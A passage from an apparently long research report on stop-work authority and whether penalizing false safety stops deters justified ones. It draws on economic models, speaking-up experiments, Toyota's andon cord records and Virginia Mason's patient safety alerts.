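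Kaplow also notes that a very large penalty can allow a stricter standard of proof. In the example above, reviewers could demand such strong evidence that they catch only 12 percent of pretexts, and raise the penalty from 20 to 100. The expected penalty for a pretext would stay at 12. If the stricter standard also led them to penalize only 0.2 percent of honest false stops and no justified ones, the honest threshold would be 5.2 percent, lower than under the smaller penalty. This reasoning assumes that people care only about the average penalty, but a worker with a mortgage may give more weight to a tiny chance of ruin.

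Vague rules cause a different problem. Calfee and Craswell (1985), in *Incentives to Comply with Uncertain Legal Standards*, explain that when people don't know exactly what a court will require, some will be less careful than they should be because violators may escape liability. Others can end up too careful, because each extra bit of care also reduces the chance of having to pay anything. Someone who may be penalized for an "unreasonable" stop has the same reason to be too careful about justifying it, and so to wait for more evidence while the hazard remains.

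Calfee and Craswell find that whether people become too cautious depends largely on the penalty for a slight violation. If violators pay for all the harm they caused, even a slight violation brings a large bill, so people may be too cautious. If they pay only for the harm beyond what the law allowed, a slight violation costs almost nothing and the incentive for excessive caution disappears. By analogy, a panel that charged a token fine for a stop just short of reasonable, and much more for an obvious sham, should discourage fewer honest stops than one with a single fixed fine.

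### The credibility of a stop

The best argument for penalties is that frequent false stops make every stop less credible. The model treats each stop as a separate event that always works. In practice, a stop is also a warning, and other people have to decide how seriously to take it. Only about one in seven stops in the table is justified without a penalty, compared with nearly one in three with the penalty and undiscerning reviewers. A manager who knew this would sensibly investigate harder in the second case.

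Takáts develops the argument formally for banks, which must report suspicious transactions to the US government. In *A Theory of “Crying Wolf”* (2006), banks risk a fine for failing to report money laundering but not for reporting an innocent customer. If the fines are too high, banks report transactions they barely suspect. In the extreme case they report everything, which gives investigators no more information than reporting nothing. American banks and other depository institutions increased their reports by about 20,000 a year between 1997 and 2000 and by about 45,000 a year between 2001 and 2004, while money laundering prosecutions peaked in 1999 and then fell. Takáts proposes lower fines and a fee for each report, arguing that each report makes all the others less useful and that banks ignore this effect.

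A fee on safety stops would follow the same logic, but the banks over-reported because they feared punishment for staying silent. Most people with stop-work authority have more reason to fear the consequences of speaking up, and where that is true, the problem is likely to be too few stops. Later evidence also casts doubt on how general the effect is. Gara, Manaresi and colleagues (2019), in *The impact of anti money laundering oversight on banks’ suspicious transaction reporting*, compared Italian banks before and after inspections and found that inspections led to more reports, not only low-quality ones.

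The best support for the argument comes from tornado warnings, about three-quarters of which are false alarms in the United States. In *False Alarms, Tornado Warnings, and Tornado Casualties*, Simmons and Sutter (2009) compared American tornadoes from 1986 to 2004. Other things being equal, a one-standard-deviation increase in an area's false-alarm ratio raised expected deaths by 12 to 29 percent. Deaths are more convincing evidence than survey answers about what people would do, although areas with many false alarms may differ in ways the analysis did not account for.

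A controlled experiment found a similar effect. Participants received computer advice about when to salt against ice, and nine additional false alarms made them moderately less likely to follow it, according to Insurance Journal's *How ‘Crying Wolf’ in Bad Weather Warnings Erodes Public Compliance* (2015). But *Cry Wolf Effect?* (Lim, Liu and Egnoto, 2019), a survey of about 4,000 residents of the southeastern United States, found that a county's actual false-alarm ratio did not predict whether people took protective action. Residents had little idea what the ratio was, and those who thought false alarms were common were, if anything, more likely to act.

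Even a real loss of trust may be worth accepting. The Japanese volcano Ontake killed 63 people when it erupted in 2014. *Socio-economic value of data-driven eruption forecasts* (Ardid, Dempsey and colleagues, 2026) estimates that acting on a forecasting system's warnings there would have cut losses by about 90 percent, despite 40 false alarms. This estimate comes from analyzing one eruption in hindsight, and it assumes that people would have kept obeying the warnings after that many false alarms.

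In the table, operators make 57 justified stops without a penalty and 32 with a penalty and undiscerning reviewers. Even if everyone took all 32 seriously, the penalty would lead people to respond to more hazards only if distrust would otherwise have made them disregard more than four in ten of the 57. That could happen with a warning siren, which people can ignore, but it is less likely with a stop, because the crane has already stopped moving. Most of the harm from lost trust would come afterwards, when someone skeptical does a hasty inspection and restarts the lift.

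### What the model leaves out

In the model, the operator can only stop or carry on, but in practice they can often check first. A 1980 medical paper, *The threshold approach to clinical decision making*, sets two thresholds and advises doctors to order a test before deciding on treatment when a case falls between them. The andon cord includes a similar step, because the call for help comes before the stop. An easy way to check would spare people many of the decisions that a penalty distorts.

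The model also assumes that people weigh chances and losses in proportion. According to prospect theory, a leading psychological account of risky choice, they give too much weight to very small probabilities and feel losses more strongly than gains (Lynn, Wormwood and colleagues, 2015, *Decision making from economic and signal detection perspectives*). A 5 percent chance of being penalized for an honest mistake could therefore affect their decisions more than the formula implies. Workers also don't know the true chance, and the chilling effect depends on what they believe it to be. In laboratory tests of whistleblower protection, by contrast, researchers can tell participants the odds.

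Reputation can work as a penalty where no rule imposes one. An employer may promise never to punish a false stop, but a worker known for them may still miss out on promotion or good shifts, so in practice F is not zero. Reputation also deters stops made on a pretext, because people who deal with each other repeatedly can refuse to cooperate with someone who abuses the right to halt. This may make a formal fine unnecessary. The same would apply to states that share a right to halt, though they might find it harder to agree on what counts as abuse.

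Finally, the operator in the model decides alone. On a real site, several people may hear the grinding noise, and each can hope that somebody else will halt the lift and take the blame. A modest penalty could then do more harm than the formula predicts, because it gives everyone a reason to wait. Colleagues can also make stopping harder by grumbling about a lost bonus, or easier by saying that they heard the noise too.

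## Experiments on speaking up, calling for help and protected reporting

The threshold model predicts that people will stop work less often when stopping becomes riskier for them, but not how much less often. Experiments can measure this because the researchers decide who is discouraged and usually know whether the hazard was real, so they can count missed stops, which workplace logs leave out. The drawback is that most of these experiments use students and small sums of money.

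### Refusing a surgeon's instruction

The experiment closest to a safety stop used a surgical simulator. In *Influence of Surgeon Behavior on Trainee Willingness to Speak Up* (2014), Barzallo Salazar, Minkoff and colleagues taught 55 medical students to burn tissue before cutting it, a basic routine in keyhole surgery. Each student then assisted a senior surgeon in a simulated removal of a fallopian tube. The surgeon followed an encouraging script with 28 randomly chosen students, with lines such as "Your opinion is important." The other 27 heard a discouraging script, with lines such as "Do what I say. Save questions for next time." The operations were otherwise identical, and in each the surgeon eventually told the student to cut without burning.

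Barzallo Salazar and colleagues counted students as speaking up only if they questioned the instruction and did not cut. In the encouraged group, 23 of 28 did so (82 percent), compared with 8 of 27 in the discouraged group (30 percent). The estimate is rough because there were so few students. A 95 percent confidence interval for the gap runs from about 30 to 75 percentage points, though even 30 points would be a large effect for a few brusque sentences.

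The students had just learned the correct order, so they had little reason to doubt that the instruction was wrong, and the surgeon didn't threaten them. A formal penalty might deter people more than the surgeon's discouragement did, but a fine that may arrive months later could also deter them less than an impatient superior at the same table. The trial had no group with a neutral surgeon, so it cannot show how much of the difference in stops came from encouragement and how much from discouragement. An employer choosing between abolishing penalties and praising people who stop would want to know which effect was larger. The trial also used a simulator, so going along with the mistake harmed no patient.

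Training people to speak up has had mixed results. *A systematic review exploring the content and outcomes of interventions* describes two studies of workshops for anesthesiologists, both using simulated operations. Pian-Smith and colleagues found an improvement, though they had told participants to expect chances to practice speaking up. *Improving anesthesiologists' ability to speak up in the operating room* (Raemer, Kolbe and colleagues, 2015) reports a randomized experiment that found no statistically significant change.

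Other researchers asked professionals what they would do in imagined cases. In *Silence That Can Be Dangerous*, the share of cancer doctors and nurses who said they would speak up about an error or a broken rule ranged from 45 to 96 percent, depending on the scenario. Potential harm to the patient predicted their answers only slightly more strongly than their own discomfort at speaking up. In *The Impact of Error-Management Climate, Error Type and Error Originator* (2010), auditors' answers also depended partly on whether their firm blamed people who admitted mistakes. If these answers are a good guide to behavior, awkwardness and blame can substantially deter people from stopping work, even where no rule punishes them for it.

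### Job protection and false reports

To find out whether protection encourages honest warnings, dishonest ones or both, researchers need to know which warnings are true. Mechtenberg, Muehlheusser and Roider (2018), in *Whistleblower Protection*, arranged this in a laboratory game with 600 participants, nearly all of them students at the University of Hamburg. They played 30 rounds in groups of four, as an employer, an employee, a prosecutor and a bystander. Each round had four steps:

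1. The employer chose whether to break a rule, which brought in 50 points and harmed the bystander.
2. The employee decided whether to request an investigation if the employer had broken the rule, and whether to request one if the employer had not.
3. The prosecutor saw only whether there was a report, and chose whether to pay for an investigation.
4. The employer chose whether to dismiss the employee, unless the employee had protection.

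Half the employees had low productivity, and the employer earned more by replacing them and keeping the rest. If reporting protected employees from dismissal, a low-productivity employee could keep their job by making a false report.

Each participant played under one set of rules. An earlier version of the paper, *Whistle-Blower Protection* (2017), called protection "belief-based" if a plausible report qualified for it and "fact-based" if the report had to turn out to be true. The table shows the percentage of employees who reported under five of the six sets of rules, with low-productivity employees first in each pair.

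| Who gets protection | True reports (low / high productivity) | False reports (low / high productivity) | Reports that prosecutors investigated |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody | 76 / 64 | 23 / 14 | 93 |
| Anyone who reports | 97 / 89 | 81 / 38 | 65 |
| Anyone whose report leads to an investigation | 90 / 81 | 72 / 27 | 79 |
| Only those whose report an investigation confirms | 92 / 80 | 19 / 5 | 79 |
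| The same, but investigators miss 30 percent of misbehavior | 86 / 76 | 22 / 17 | 73 |

The chilling effect is easiest to isolate among high-productivity employees. Without protection, employers dismissed only 1 percent of those who kept quiet but about 30 percent of those who reported, even though firing them cost the employer money. For these employees, protection only removed that risk, and their true reports rose from 64 to 89 percent. For low-productivity employees, the increase also reflects the chance to keep a job they would otherwise have lost.

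False reports rose even more than true ones. Of the 44 participants who played a high-productivity employee with an innocent employer under the most generous rule, ten made a false report every time. These ten were on average more averse to risk than the 16 who never did, and they seem to have acted less out of greed than to protect themselves against a dismissal that almost never happened. In a further version of the game, the employer lost 10 points for every investigation, but this did not significantly reduce false reports.

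Prosecutors responded by trusting reports less. Misbehavior was investigated roughly 71 percent of the time with no protection, 62 percent when any report earned protection and 70 percent when only confirmed reports did. These estimates come from multiplying the rates in the table and allowing for the few investigations that began without a report. The article published in 2020 concludes that protection increased reporting but did not bring the expected gains in detection or deterrence, mainly because prosecutors were less inclined to investigate. This is good experimental support for the worry that false alarms make people less likely to act on true ones. It applies less directly to safety stops, because they take effect before anyone has to believe them.

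The results also seem at first to favor protecting only people who turn out to be right. That rule cut false reports to 19 and 5 percent, and true reports were not significantly less common than when any report earned protection. True reports fell a little further when investigators made mistakes, but not significantly.

But the employees in this game always knew what the employer had done, so every false report was deliberate, like a pretextual stop. Someone who rightly stops a job over an unlikely hazard will usually turn out to be wrong, and a rule that protects only stops where the hazard is confirmed would leave that person unprotected. The experiment therefore supports denying protection to people who knowingly raise a false alarm, but it provides little evidence about people who are unsure.

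The stakes were also low. Dismissal cost an employee 40 points, worth about €2.67, and the researchers paid out only three of the 30 rounds. People with a real salary to lose might be more afraid to report, and more tempted to make a false report to protect their job.

### Punishments chosen by managers

In *The Honesty Penalty* (July 2026), Sloof, Tait and van de Ven studied what happens when a warning means giving up an ambitious project. They put 264 participants into teams of one manager and two workers. The workers did simple but error-prone tasks and learned privately whether they had made a mistake, which they could then disclose or hide. The manager chose between an ambitious project, which paid each member €10 or €20 if it succeeded and €2 if it failed, and a backup that always paid €4. Any mistake guaranteed that the ambitious project would fail. Afterwards the manager could deduct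 up to €2 in total from the workers' pay.

Managers who heard of a mistake switched to the backup about 95 percent of the time, so a disclosure worked much like a halt. Workers still hid 34 percent of their mistakes. Teams that hid a mistake earned an average of €2.17 per member before punishments, compared with €3.88 for teams that disclosed one.

Managers punished the team as a whole less when someone owned up than when the project failed without a disclosure, but they divided the punishment unevenly. A worker who was the only one to disclose lost €0.54 on average, while one who hid a mistake that a teammate's disclosure made harmless lost only €0.09. Overall, disclosing a mistake raised a worker's punishment by €0.18. This is the "honesty penalty" of the title, and it shows how a manager can value warnings and still give workers a reason not to be the one who speaks up.

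An extra €0.18 is a poor explanation for hiding a mistake when disclosing it could save a worker nearly €2. In a second experiment, with 144 new participants, workers who expected others to disclose were more likely to do so too, which is evidence against the idea that they were leaving disclosure to their teammates. Sloof and colleagues suggest that workers also wanted to look competent. They conclude that the possibility of punishment alone may deter disclosure, but the design can't establish this because every manager in both experiments could punish, so there was no punishment-free group to compare with.

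The second experiment raised the maximum punishment to €12 and the gap between the two possible prizes to €32. Workers hid 43 percent of their mistakes, which was not a statistically significant increase over the first experiment. The honesty penalty was not statistically significant this time either. Bigger prizes did not make workers hide more mistakes in either experiment. In the first experiment, keeping the same team together for ten rounds did not make workers hide fewer. Managers of those stable teams punished disclosure about as much as managers whose teams changed every round, although they might have been expected to build a reputation for leniency.

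The researchers also asked 243 people to imagine managing a factory with a careless mechanic. On average, they gave a mechanic who admitted a mistake a bonus of $874 when a good day's profit was $600, and $674 when it was $10,000. Higher stakes did not lead to harsher punishment when the money and workers were real, which is a reason for caution about the studies of doctors and auditors, since those also relied on imagined cases.

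People's willingness to give a warning also depends on whether they expect it to achieve anything. In *To hide or not to hide?*, Baader, Bowen and colleagues (2024) varied how likely the organization was to respond to a reported mistake and whether participants could report it anonymously, which reduced their fear of being fired. Making a response more likely and allowing anonymity together raised reporting by about 20 percentage points. Stop-work authority partly solves the problem of unresponsiveness because the work stops immediately, but workers may still not bother to use it if they expect the supervisor to restart the work unchanged.

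Even a sincere promise to protect whistleblowers can make reporting seem riskier if it describes retaliation vividly. James Wainberg and Stephen Perreault found this effect when they tested whistleblower policies for a hypothetical auditing firm, according to the business magazine CFO. They think a list of forbidden reprisals makes readers picture those reprisals happening to them. A company could avoid this by describing the protection in plain terms and giving examples of people who stopped work and were thanked for it.

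### Calls for help in hospitals

The largest experiment, usually known as MERIT, took place in working hospitals and tested medical emergency teams, which are groups of specialists whom ward staff can summon before a patient's heart stops. Hillman, Chen and colleagues (2005), in *Introduction of the medical emergency team (MET) system*, randomly assigned 12 Australian hospitals to introduce such teams and 11 to continue as before. Staff could call the team when a patient met set criteria, such as a pulse below 40 or above 140, or when they were seriously worried about the patient. The study period lasted six months, after four months of preparation.

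Hospitals with the new teams had 8.7 emergency calls per 1,000 admissions, almost three times the 3.1 in the comparison hospitals. But Hillman and colleagues also checked which patients had met the criteria, to count the calls that staff should have made but didn't. Staff had called the team for only 30 percent of the patients who met the criteria and later went to intensive care. In the comparison hospitals, the figure was 9 percent. Staff did better with the most serious cases. *Six year audit of cardiac arrests and medical emergency team calls* reports that staff failed to call before 30 percent of cardiac arrests in patients who had met the criteria.

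These staff had permission, training and written thresholds, but still failed to make most of the calls warranted before intensive care admissions. The trial did not vary the penalty for calling, so it cannot show how many of the missed calls were due to fear. Some staff may have missed the signs or thought they could manage the patient themselves. The trial does show that staff can fail to make many warranted calls even when they have a written right to call for help, clear criteria and no formal punishment for a mistaken call.

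The additional calls did not clearly help patients. The combined rate of cardiac arrests, unexpected deaths and unplanned intensive care admissions was 5.31 per 1,000 admissions in hospitals with the teams and 5.86 in the others, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Taken at face value, the difference would mean about ten extra calls for each event prevented. A skeptic could reasonably see this as evidence that making it easier to call mostly produces false alarms.

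There are other explanations. Hillman and colleagues noted that nobody called the team for many patients. Cardiac arrests and unexpected deaths also fell across the two groups of hospitals combined, which made any difference between them harder to detect. An early call also helps only if the team has an effective treatment to offer. None of the hospitals assigned to introduce the teams had abandoned them by 2006, according to Hillman, who led the trial.

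### The missing test of a penalty for false stops

None of these experiments penalized people for honestly stopping when there turned out to be no hazard. In the surgical trial, the error was always real. Workers in *The Honesty Penalty* could disclose only mistakes they had made. Mechtenberg and colleagues allowed false reports without fining anyone for them, and their strictest rule only withheld a benefit. The experiments support the general claim that discouragement and retaliation suppress warnings, but they don't estimate how many justified stops a fine for false ones would prevent.

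Penalties for mistakes can also be useful. *Effects of monetary reward and punishment on information checking behaviour* reports two data-entry experiments with 90 participants each, the second with clinical students and a safety-critical cover story. Participants who lost money for errors checked their work more often and for longer than those whose errors had no consequences, and made fewer mistakes. Rewards for accuracy worked about as well. A fine for false stops might similarly lead people to check again before they halt a job, which would be welcome when there is time to check but dangerous when a load could fall in the meantime.

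A direct test would be fairly easy to design. Participants would see ambiguous signs of a hazard while doing a task that earns money, and could halt the task at any time. The researchers would randomly vary the fine for a false stop and the accuracy of the reviewers who impose it, and would secretly give a few participants a reason to want a delay. The results would show whether people respond as the threshold model predicts, or whether even a small chance of an unfair fine frightens them into carrying on.

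A halt by an organization would be harder to test. MERIT randomized whole hospitals, but an individual nurse or doctor made each call, and a mistaken call took up only a team's time. A halt by a company or a state can cause far greater losses and depend on several people. An experiment could have small groups decide whether to halt, with one member seeing the warning signs and another controlling the switch. It could measure how often a penalty on the group stops the warning from reaching the member who controls the switch.

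## What Toyota's line records show

Students in a laboratory risk a few euros when they speak up, while Toyota's assembly workers can interrupt a line that produces about one car a minute. They do so thousands of times a week. Many of their calls are about a badly fitted part or a job that is running late, so the records cannot show how many dangers workers catch. But they give a rough idea of how often people will interrupt expensive work when their employer wants them to, and what the interruptions cost.

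### How a pull becomes a stop

Toyota explained the system in a 1992 booklet, and Lean Blog's *What Toyota’s 1992 Booklet Says About Stopping the Line* quotes the main passage. A worker who notices something abnormal pulls an overhead rope or presses a button. This lights a numbered lamp on a large signboard called the andon (Japanese for a paper lantern). The line stops when it reaches the next "fixed position", the point where one complete job ends.

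The timing comes from Liker and Meier's *The Toyota Way Fieldbook*, as summarized in Lean Blog's *No, One Toyota Worker Can’t Stop the Whole Factory*. Mark Graban, a consultant who began his career as an engineer at General Motors, writes the blog.

1. The worker pulls the cord. A yellow light comes on and an alarm or a tune plays, but the line keeps moving.
2. A team leader sees the station number on the board and goes there, normally within seconds.
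3. The two of them have perhaps 5 to 30 seconds to correct the problem before the line reaches the fixed position.
4. If they succeed, the leader pulls the cord again. This cancels the stop and the light goes back to green.
5. If they fail, or if nobody comes, the light turns red and that segment of the line stops.

Most pulls end at step 4 without stopping the line. But stopping is the default, because the leader has to act to keep the line moving. If the leader is late or undecided, the worker's pull stops the line.

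Toyota gave two reasons for waiting until the fixed position to stop the line. The delay gives the supervisor time to help, and it means that everyone stops between jobs, so nobody leaves a bolt half-tightened and forgets to finish it. Waiting suits a defect such as a faulty seat belt better than an emergency such as a trapped hand. Lean Blog's *What Is an Andon Cord?* points out that plants also have other ways to stop a line.

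Toyota also limits how far a stop spreads by dividing a long assembly line into segments with small stocks of cars between them. These stocks amount to no more than about ten minutes of work in total. When one segment stops, the next can keep working from the stock. Restarting is still slow. Liker and Meier compare it to cars at a green light, which set off one after another.

Ford had a stop cord decades before Toyota became famous for one. Lean Blog's *Where Was Toyota's First Andon Cord?* describes a 1931 book in which Edwin Norwood reported that Ford let any worker at its River Rouge complex stop the conveyor and expected them to do so. The cord stopped the conveyor at once and lit a lamp in a control room, which sent a mechanic if the stoppage lasted more than two minutes. Toyota installed its first andon on an engine line, probably in the 1950s. A worker who was falling behind first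 called for help by pressing a button that lit a yellow lamp, and the line stopped only if the team could not catch up in time. Toyota's managers had studied River Rouge in 1950, though nobody has shown that they copied the cord.

### Counting pulls and counting stops

The best-known figures come from a BBC report, *The triumph of lean production*. Schifferes (2007) wrote that workers at Toyota's plant in Georgetown, Kentucky, pulled the cord 2,000 times a week, while those at Ford's new truck plant in Dearborn, Michigan, pulled it twice a week. He did not say who counted the pulls or how.

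Miller's *How Many Times Do You Pull the Andon Cord Each Day?* cites a much higher figure for Georgetown from the virtual tour on the plant's website, an average of 5,000 pulls a day for about 2,000 vehicles. According to the website, the line stops only if the team leader cannot solve the problem within the time allotted for the job.

Of these sources, only Mishina's Harvard Business School case on the same plant, *Toyota Motor Manufacturing, U.S.A., Inc.* (1992), gives separate counts of pulls and stops. On average, a worker pulled the cord nearly a dozen times per shift, and typically one of those pulls stopped the line.

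| First source | Figure | What it counts | Per five-day week |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mishina, Georgetown | Nearly 12 pulls and about 1 stop per worker per shift | Pulls and stops separately | Depends on the number of workers |
| The plant's virtual tour, via Miller | 5,000 a day | Pulls | 25,000 |
| Schifferes, Georgetown | 2,000 a week | Described as pulls; method unknown | 2,000 |
| Schifferes, Ford Dearborn | 2 a week | Described as pulls; method unknown | 2 |

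The plant's weekly figure is more than twelve times the BBC's. Part of the difference could be that the sources included different lines. According to the tour, each job took 55 seconds. Two eight-hour shifts at that pace produce about 1,050 vehicles, so a plant building 2,000 a day presumably had two lines. If the BBC's source covered only one of them, that would explain only a factor of two.

More likely, the BBC figure counts stops. Schifferes describes a worker who pulls the cord, "stopping the production line", as if every pull stopped it. If one pull in twelve stops the line, 25,000 pulls a week produce about 2,100 stops, very close to his figure of 2,000. The match could be a coincidence, since the ratio is fifteen years older than his article. Still, 2,000 a week looks too low for pulls. At Mishina's rate, 33 workers on one shift a day would make that many, and a plant of this size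 must have far more people on its lines.

If this is right, Georgetown's workers called for help far more often than the famous figure suggests, and the line stopped far more often than most accounts of the cord imply. Visitors notice the calls more than the stops. Graban writes in *Psychological Safety* that chimes and music play almost continually in Toyota plants, but that he saw only one stop during a visit to a Japanese plant in 2012.

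### Whether thousands of pulls are too many

None of these sources reports what share of the pulls found a real problem, so we can't judge whether thousands of pulls are overuse. A substantial share probably found nothing, because Toyota expects workers to pull the cord even when they only suspect that something is wrong.

On his 2012 visit, Graban counted about one team leader for every eight workers. If each worker pulls the cord a dozen times in an eight-hour shift, the leader gets a call every five minutes on average. At 30 seconds a call, the leader spends 48 minutes answering them, a tenth of the shift. This estimate is rough because it combines a Kentucky figure from 1992 with a Japanese one from 2012 and leaves out any time spent on the underlying cause.

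The full stops lose more production, because a whole segment stands idle. But a visitor from the training company Gemba Academy reported that Toyota's Kyushu plant aimed to build 97 percent of its planned output, and that one line was at 98 percent that day. That line had therefore lost about 2 percent of its planned output to stops and all other problems combined, although the planners may already have allowed for some stops.

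The call for help is what keeps most false alarms cheap, and the threshold model from earlier can show by how much. With a stop costing 5 and an accident 100, the crane operator's threshold was 5 percent. Now suppose the operator can call a colleague at a cost of 0.1, and the colleague can always tell in time whether the hazard is real. Calling costs 0.1 every time, plus 5 for the stop when there is a hazard. With p as the chance of a hazard, calling beats carrying on when

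100p > 0.1 + 5p

which is true for any p above about 0.1 percent. The operator should therefore call about hazards nearly fifty times less likely than those that would justify an immediate stop, and none of the false calls halts the lift. The advantage shrinks if the colleague is slow or often wrong, and it can disappear if the load may fall during the check. Anyone designing graded halts for AI training would have to ask how long a safe check takes.

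Toyota also learns from the pulls. Rockwell Automation's *Andon Solution Delivers Better Decision Making at Toyota*, a supplier's account, describes a database of pulls and stops that supervisors can search for patterns by time or shift. Takehiko Harada, a Toyota veteran whose book Lean Blog cites, wanted team leaders to spend quiet periods investigating the causes of earlier pulls. This learning depends on workers pulling the cord for small problems, because a log of only serious failures would reveal problems too late. Taiichi Ohno, the Toyota manager most closely associated with the production system, reportedly thought that a line that never stopped was either extremely good or extremely bad.

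A manufacturer that avoids small stops may also have to make a large one later. In 2024 Carlos Tavares, then chief executive of the carmaker Stellantis, complained that too many trucks from its Sterling Heights plant needed repairs. He told analysts that when the backlog got bad enough, the company had to stop the main plant to clear it.

Even Toyota sometimes knowingly lets a defect through. Brad Schmidt, Graban's guide in 2012, said leaders might have to choose between losing $1 million now by stopping the line and losing $10 million later by carrying on. A steering wheel may be easy to fix at the end of the line, but a wiring harness deep inside the car is not. A worker is free to raise the problem in either case, and the leaders decide whether it justifies a long stop.

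Hospital alarms are a much better example of overuse. Monitors, pumps and ventilators can sound several hundred alarms per patient per day, and perhaps 85 to 99 percent do not signal danger, according to *High-Reliability Health Care*. Staff respond by ignoring the alarms, turning them down or switching them off. Toyota's leaders also hear signals all day, but a person chose to send each one, and someone goes to the station every time. If leaders stopped going, people could easily start to ignore the andon too.

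The supervisor's reaction also helps keep the cord easy to pull. According to Lean Blog, the worker who pulls it faces the consequences at once, when a lamp lights over the station and a supervisor walks over, while the consequences of letting a defect pass come later and usually fall on someone else. A sigh from the supervisor makes pulling the cord more unpleasant without giving the worker any more reason to stop a defect. Gary Convis, who ran the Georgetown plant, told visitors that he expected only two things of his workers, to "come to work, and pull the cord" (Bodek, 2013, *Come to Work, But Don't Pull the Cord*). This fits the view that workers pull freely because nobody blames them for it. Most of the evidence for that view comes from consultants and visitors who admire Toyota, and none of them compares pulls under lenient and harsh supervisors at the same plant.

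### Why Ford's workers pulled so rarely

Schifferes blamed Ford's two pulls a week on "generations of mistrust" between workers and managers. He compared only two plants, which differed in many other ways.

Different counting rules could explain only part of the gap. Suppose the BBC's sources counted every pull at Georgetown but only full stops at Dearborn. If one pull in twelve stopped the line, Georgetown would still have had about 170 stops a week, more than eighty times as many as Dearborn. Unless the Dearborn figure is wrong or covers only a small part of the plant, the difference is too large to be an accident of measurement.

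The plant's age does not explain it well either. A new factory usually has plenty of faults to sort out, which should lead to more pulls. Its workers may not yet have been used to the cord, but Ford had tried to prepare for that. Jeffrey Liker, co-author of the handbook on Toyota, said in Lean Blog's *2,000 vs. 2* that Ford worked with former Toyota staff for a couple of years before the plant opened. Ford also created team leaders who were free to answer calls.

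Ford's finance department then told the plant that it would compare the plant's output and quality with those of Kentucky Truck, which built the same trucks without team leaders, and that the new role would be eliminated if it did not prove its value. Liker thinks this pressure, an old system of assigning jobs by seniority, and a history of bad relations together defeated the experiment. He accepts the BBC's explanation but considers it incomplete. He also believes the approach would have worked with more time, though he admits he cannot prove it.

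None of these accounts describes Ford punishing anyone for pulling the cord. Workers may have feared punishment, but they may also have thought that nobody who could help would come, or that managers preferred to repair defects after the truck left the line. In Lean Blog's *Did Ford's Andon Cord Problem Ever Get Fixed?* (2026), a former Ford coach says that this preference for later repairs prevailed at another Ford plant, which had won a prize for its production methods. Even a legally binding promise of no reprisals would not have changed that preference or brought help faster.

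National culture does not explain this well. Georgetown is an American plant, and Schmidt told Graban that speaking up does not come naturally to Japanese workers either, because they value harmony so much. Belonging to the Toyota group did not guarantee a good response. In 2019 an employee at a West Virginia plant run by Hino, a Toyota subsidiary, complained in an online review that team leaders could not step in to help because they were usually covering empty stations.

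It is unclear whether Ford has changed since 2007. Former Ford managers and other experts told Graban that the culture improved under Alan Mulally, chief executive from 2006 to 2014, and then slipped back. But almost all of his Ford sources left between 2003 and 2008, so they knew most of this secondhand. He later read about sixty online reviews by workers at three Ford plants for Lean Blog's *Thirty Years Later, “Keep the Line Running” Is Still the Message* (2026). One reviewer in Louisville wrote that only numbers mattered and "the line doesn't stop". Graban found similar complaints about BMW and Mercedes-Benz plants in the American South, but warned that anonymous reviews cannot establish how a plant operates.

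### Patient safety alerts at Virginia Mason

Virginia Mason, a hospital in Seattle, tried to bring the cord into medicine. Its executives visited Toyota in 2002 and were amazed to see an assembly worker stop a line without anyone shouting. A survey of their own staff showed that most expected to be punished or fired for reporting their mistakes. Some executives worried instead that there would be too many stops. Cathie Furman, the head of quality, said errors were so common in health care that the fear was "we would never get the line started again" (Virginia Mason Institute's *Safety Crusade*).

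The hospital launched its patient safety alerts that autumn. Staff who saw harm or a near miss could raise an alert, and a senior executive had to stop other work immediately and respond. Dismissing an alert was harder than raising one, because an executive who thought the event did not qualify needed Furman's agreement. She took doubtful cases to the chief executive, Gary Kaplan.

At first, Virginia Mason counted only "significant" events. Staff and executives argued for so long about what the word meant that they delayed fixing the problems. The US offshore regulator later left the same word out of its stop-work rule. In February 2005 Virginia Mason dropped the requirement and began accepting every concern about a patient's safety or well-being, then sorting them by severity. About 1 percent were red, meaning a serious threat, and 8 percent were orange. The rest were yellow, which could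 include an out-of-date tuna sandwich or a faulty elevator.

The number of alerts then grew quickly. Staff had raised more than 15,000 by about 2010, or roughly 150 a month since the launch. They raised the 50,000th in September 2014, and by the end of that year the average was 879 a month, according to Virginia Mason Institute's *Embedding a System to Protect Patient Safety*. The hospital's goal was 1,000 a month. If the earlier proportions still held, about nine of the 879 were red and 70 were orange.

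Neither account gives the number of alerts that turned out to be unfounded. After 2005 the hospital had less reason to count them, because even a minor worry, such as one about a sandwich, was a valid alert whether or not it proved correct. The change prevented many arguments, but it also means that nobody can calculate a false-alarm rate from the published figures. The figures do show that the hospital kept treating patients as alerts multiplied, without the paralysis people had feared, partly because most alerts were closer to a maintenance request than to a halted operation.

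Some alerts did stop treatment. In one case, a nurse about to give chemotherapy noticed that the patient had not had two required tests. The doctor told her to go ahead anyway. She called the chief of cancer services, who backed her. The doctor then phoned the nurse and berated her for reporting him. The hospital treated that call as a separate safety event and took the doctor off duty while it investigated. The hospital's two accounts differ on whether the nurse or the chief raised the second alert, but according to both, the story persuaded other staff that executives would support them. Penalizing the doctor for retaliating made the next alert less risky for everyone else.

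The system did not prevent the hospital's most notorious error. In November 2004, two years after the launch, a technician filled a syringe with antiseptic instead of contrast dye, and Mary McClinton, a 69-year-old patient, died after a doctor injected it. The antiseptic, dye and saline were all clear and stood in identical steel bowls. Robert Caplan, a doctor at the hospital, said later that people had earlier come into the room, seen the bowls and wondered whether they were safe. None of them had raised an alert. The hospital afterwards put the antiseptic on swab sticks so that no one could draw it into a syringe.

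Virginia Mason credits the alerts with large savings. Its spending on liability insurance fell by 26 percent from 2007 to 2008 and by another 12 percent the next year, and liability claims fell by 74 percent between May 2005 and May 2015. These figures come from the hospital's own institute and include no comparison hospitals. The claims figure also starts only six months after McClinton's death. Over the same period, the hospital began apologizing to injured patients, paying their extra costs promptly and redesigning much of its work on Toyota's model. Any of these changes could have reduced claims without reducing injuries. Skeptical Scalpel's *Lean methodology and patient safety* (2016), a blog post prompted by press coverage of Virginia Mason, cites an earlier literature review that found significant gaps in the research on lean methods in health care.

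The evidence is stronger that staff became more willing to report. Alerts rose for years, and in a 2013 survey that 88 percent of staff answered, 80 percent said that people spoke up freely about threats to patients. The other 20 percent did not give that answer, even after a decade of executive support, thank-you messages and an annual award in McClinton's name. Only 16 percent of staff took part in the 2004 survey, so the two years are hard to compare. In 2011 the hospital's leaders concluded that some employees still did not feel safe raising an alert, and they started a program to improve how colleagues treated one another.

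## Official counts of safety stops and work refusals

Virginia Mason counted every alert because its leaders wanted more of them, but governments usually learn of a stop only when the employer disputes it. Official figures are therefore a poor guide to how often people stop work. They are still a sensible place to look for overuse, because an employer who thinks a stop is baseless has good reason to challenge it.

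### Disputed stops in Sweden

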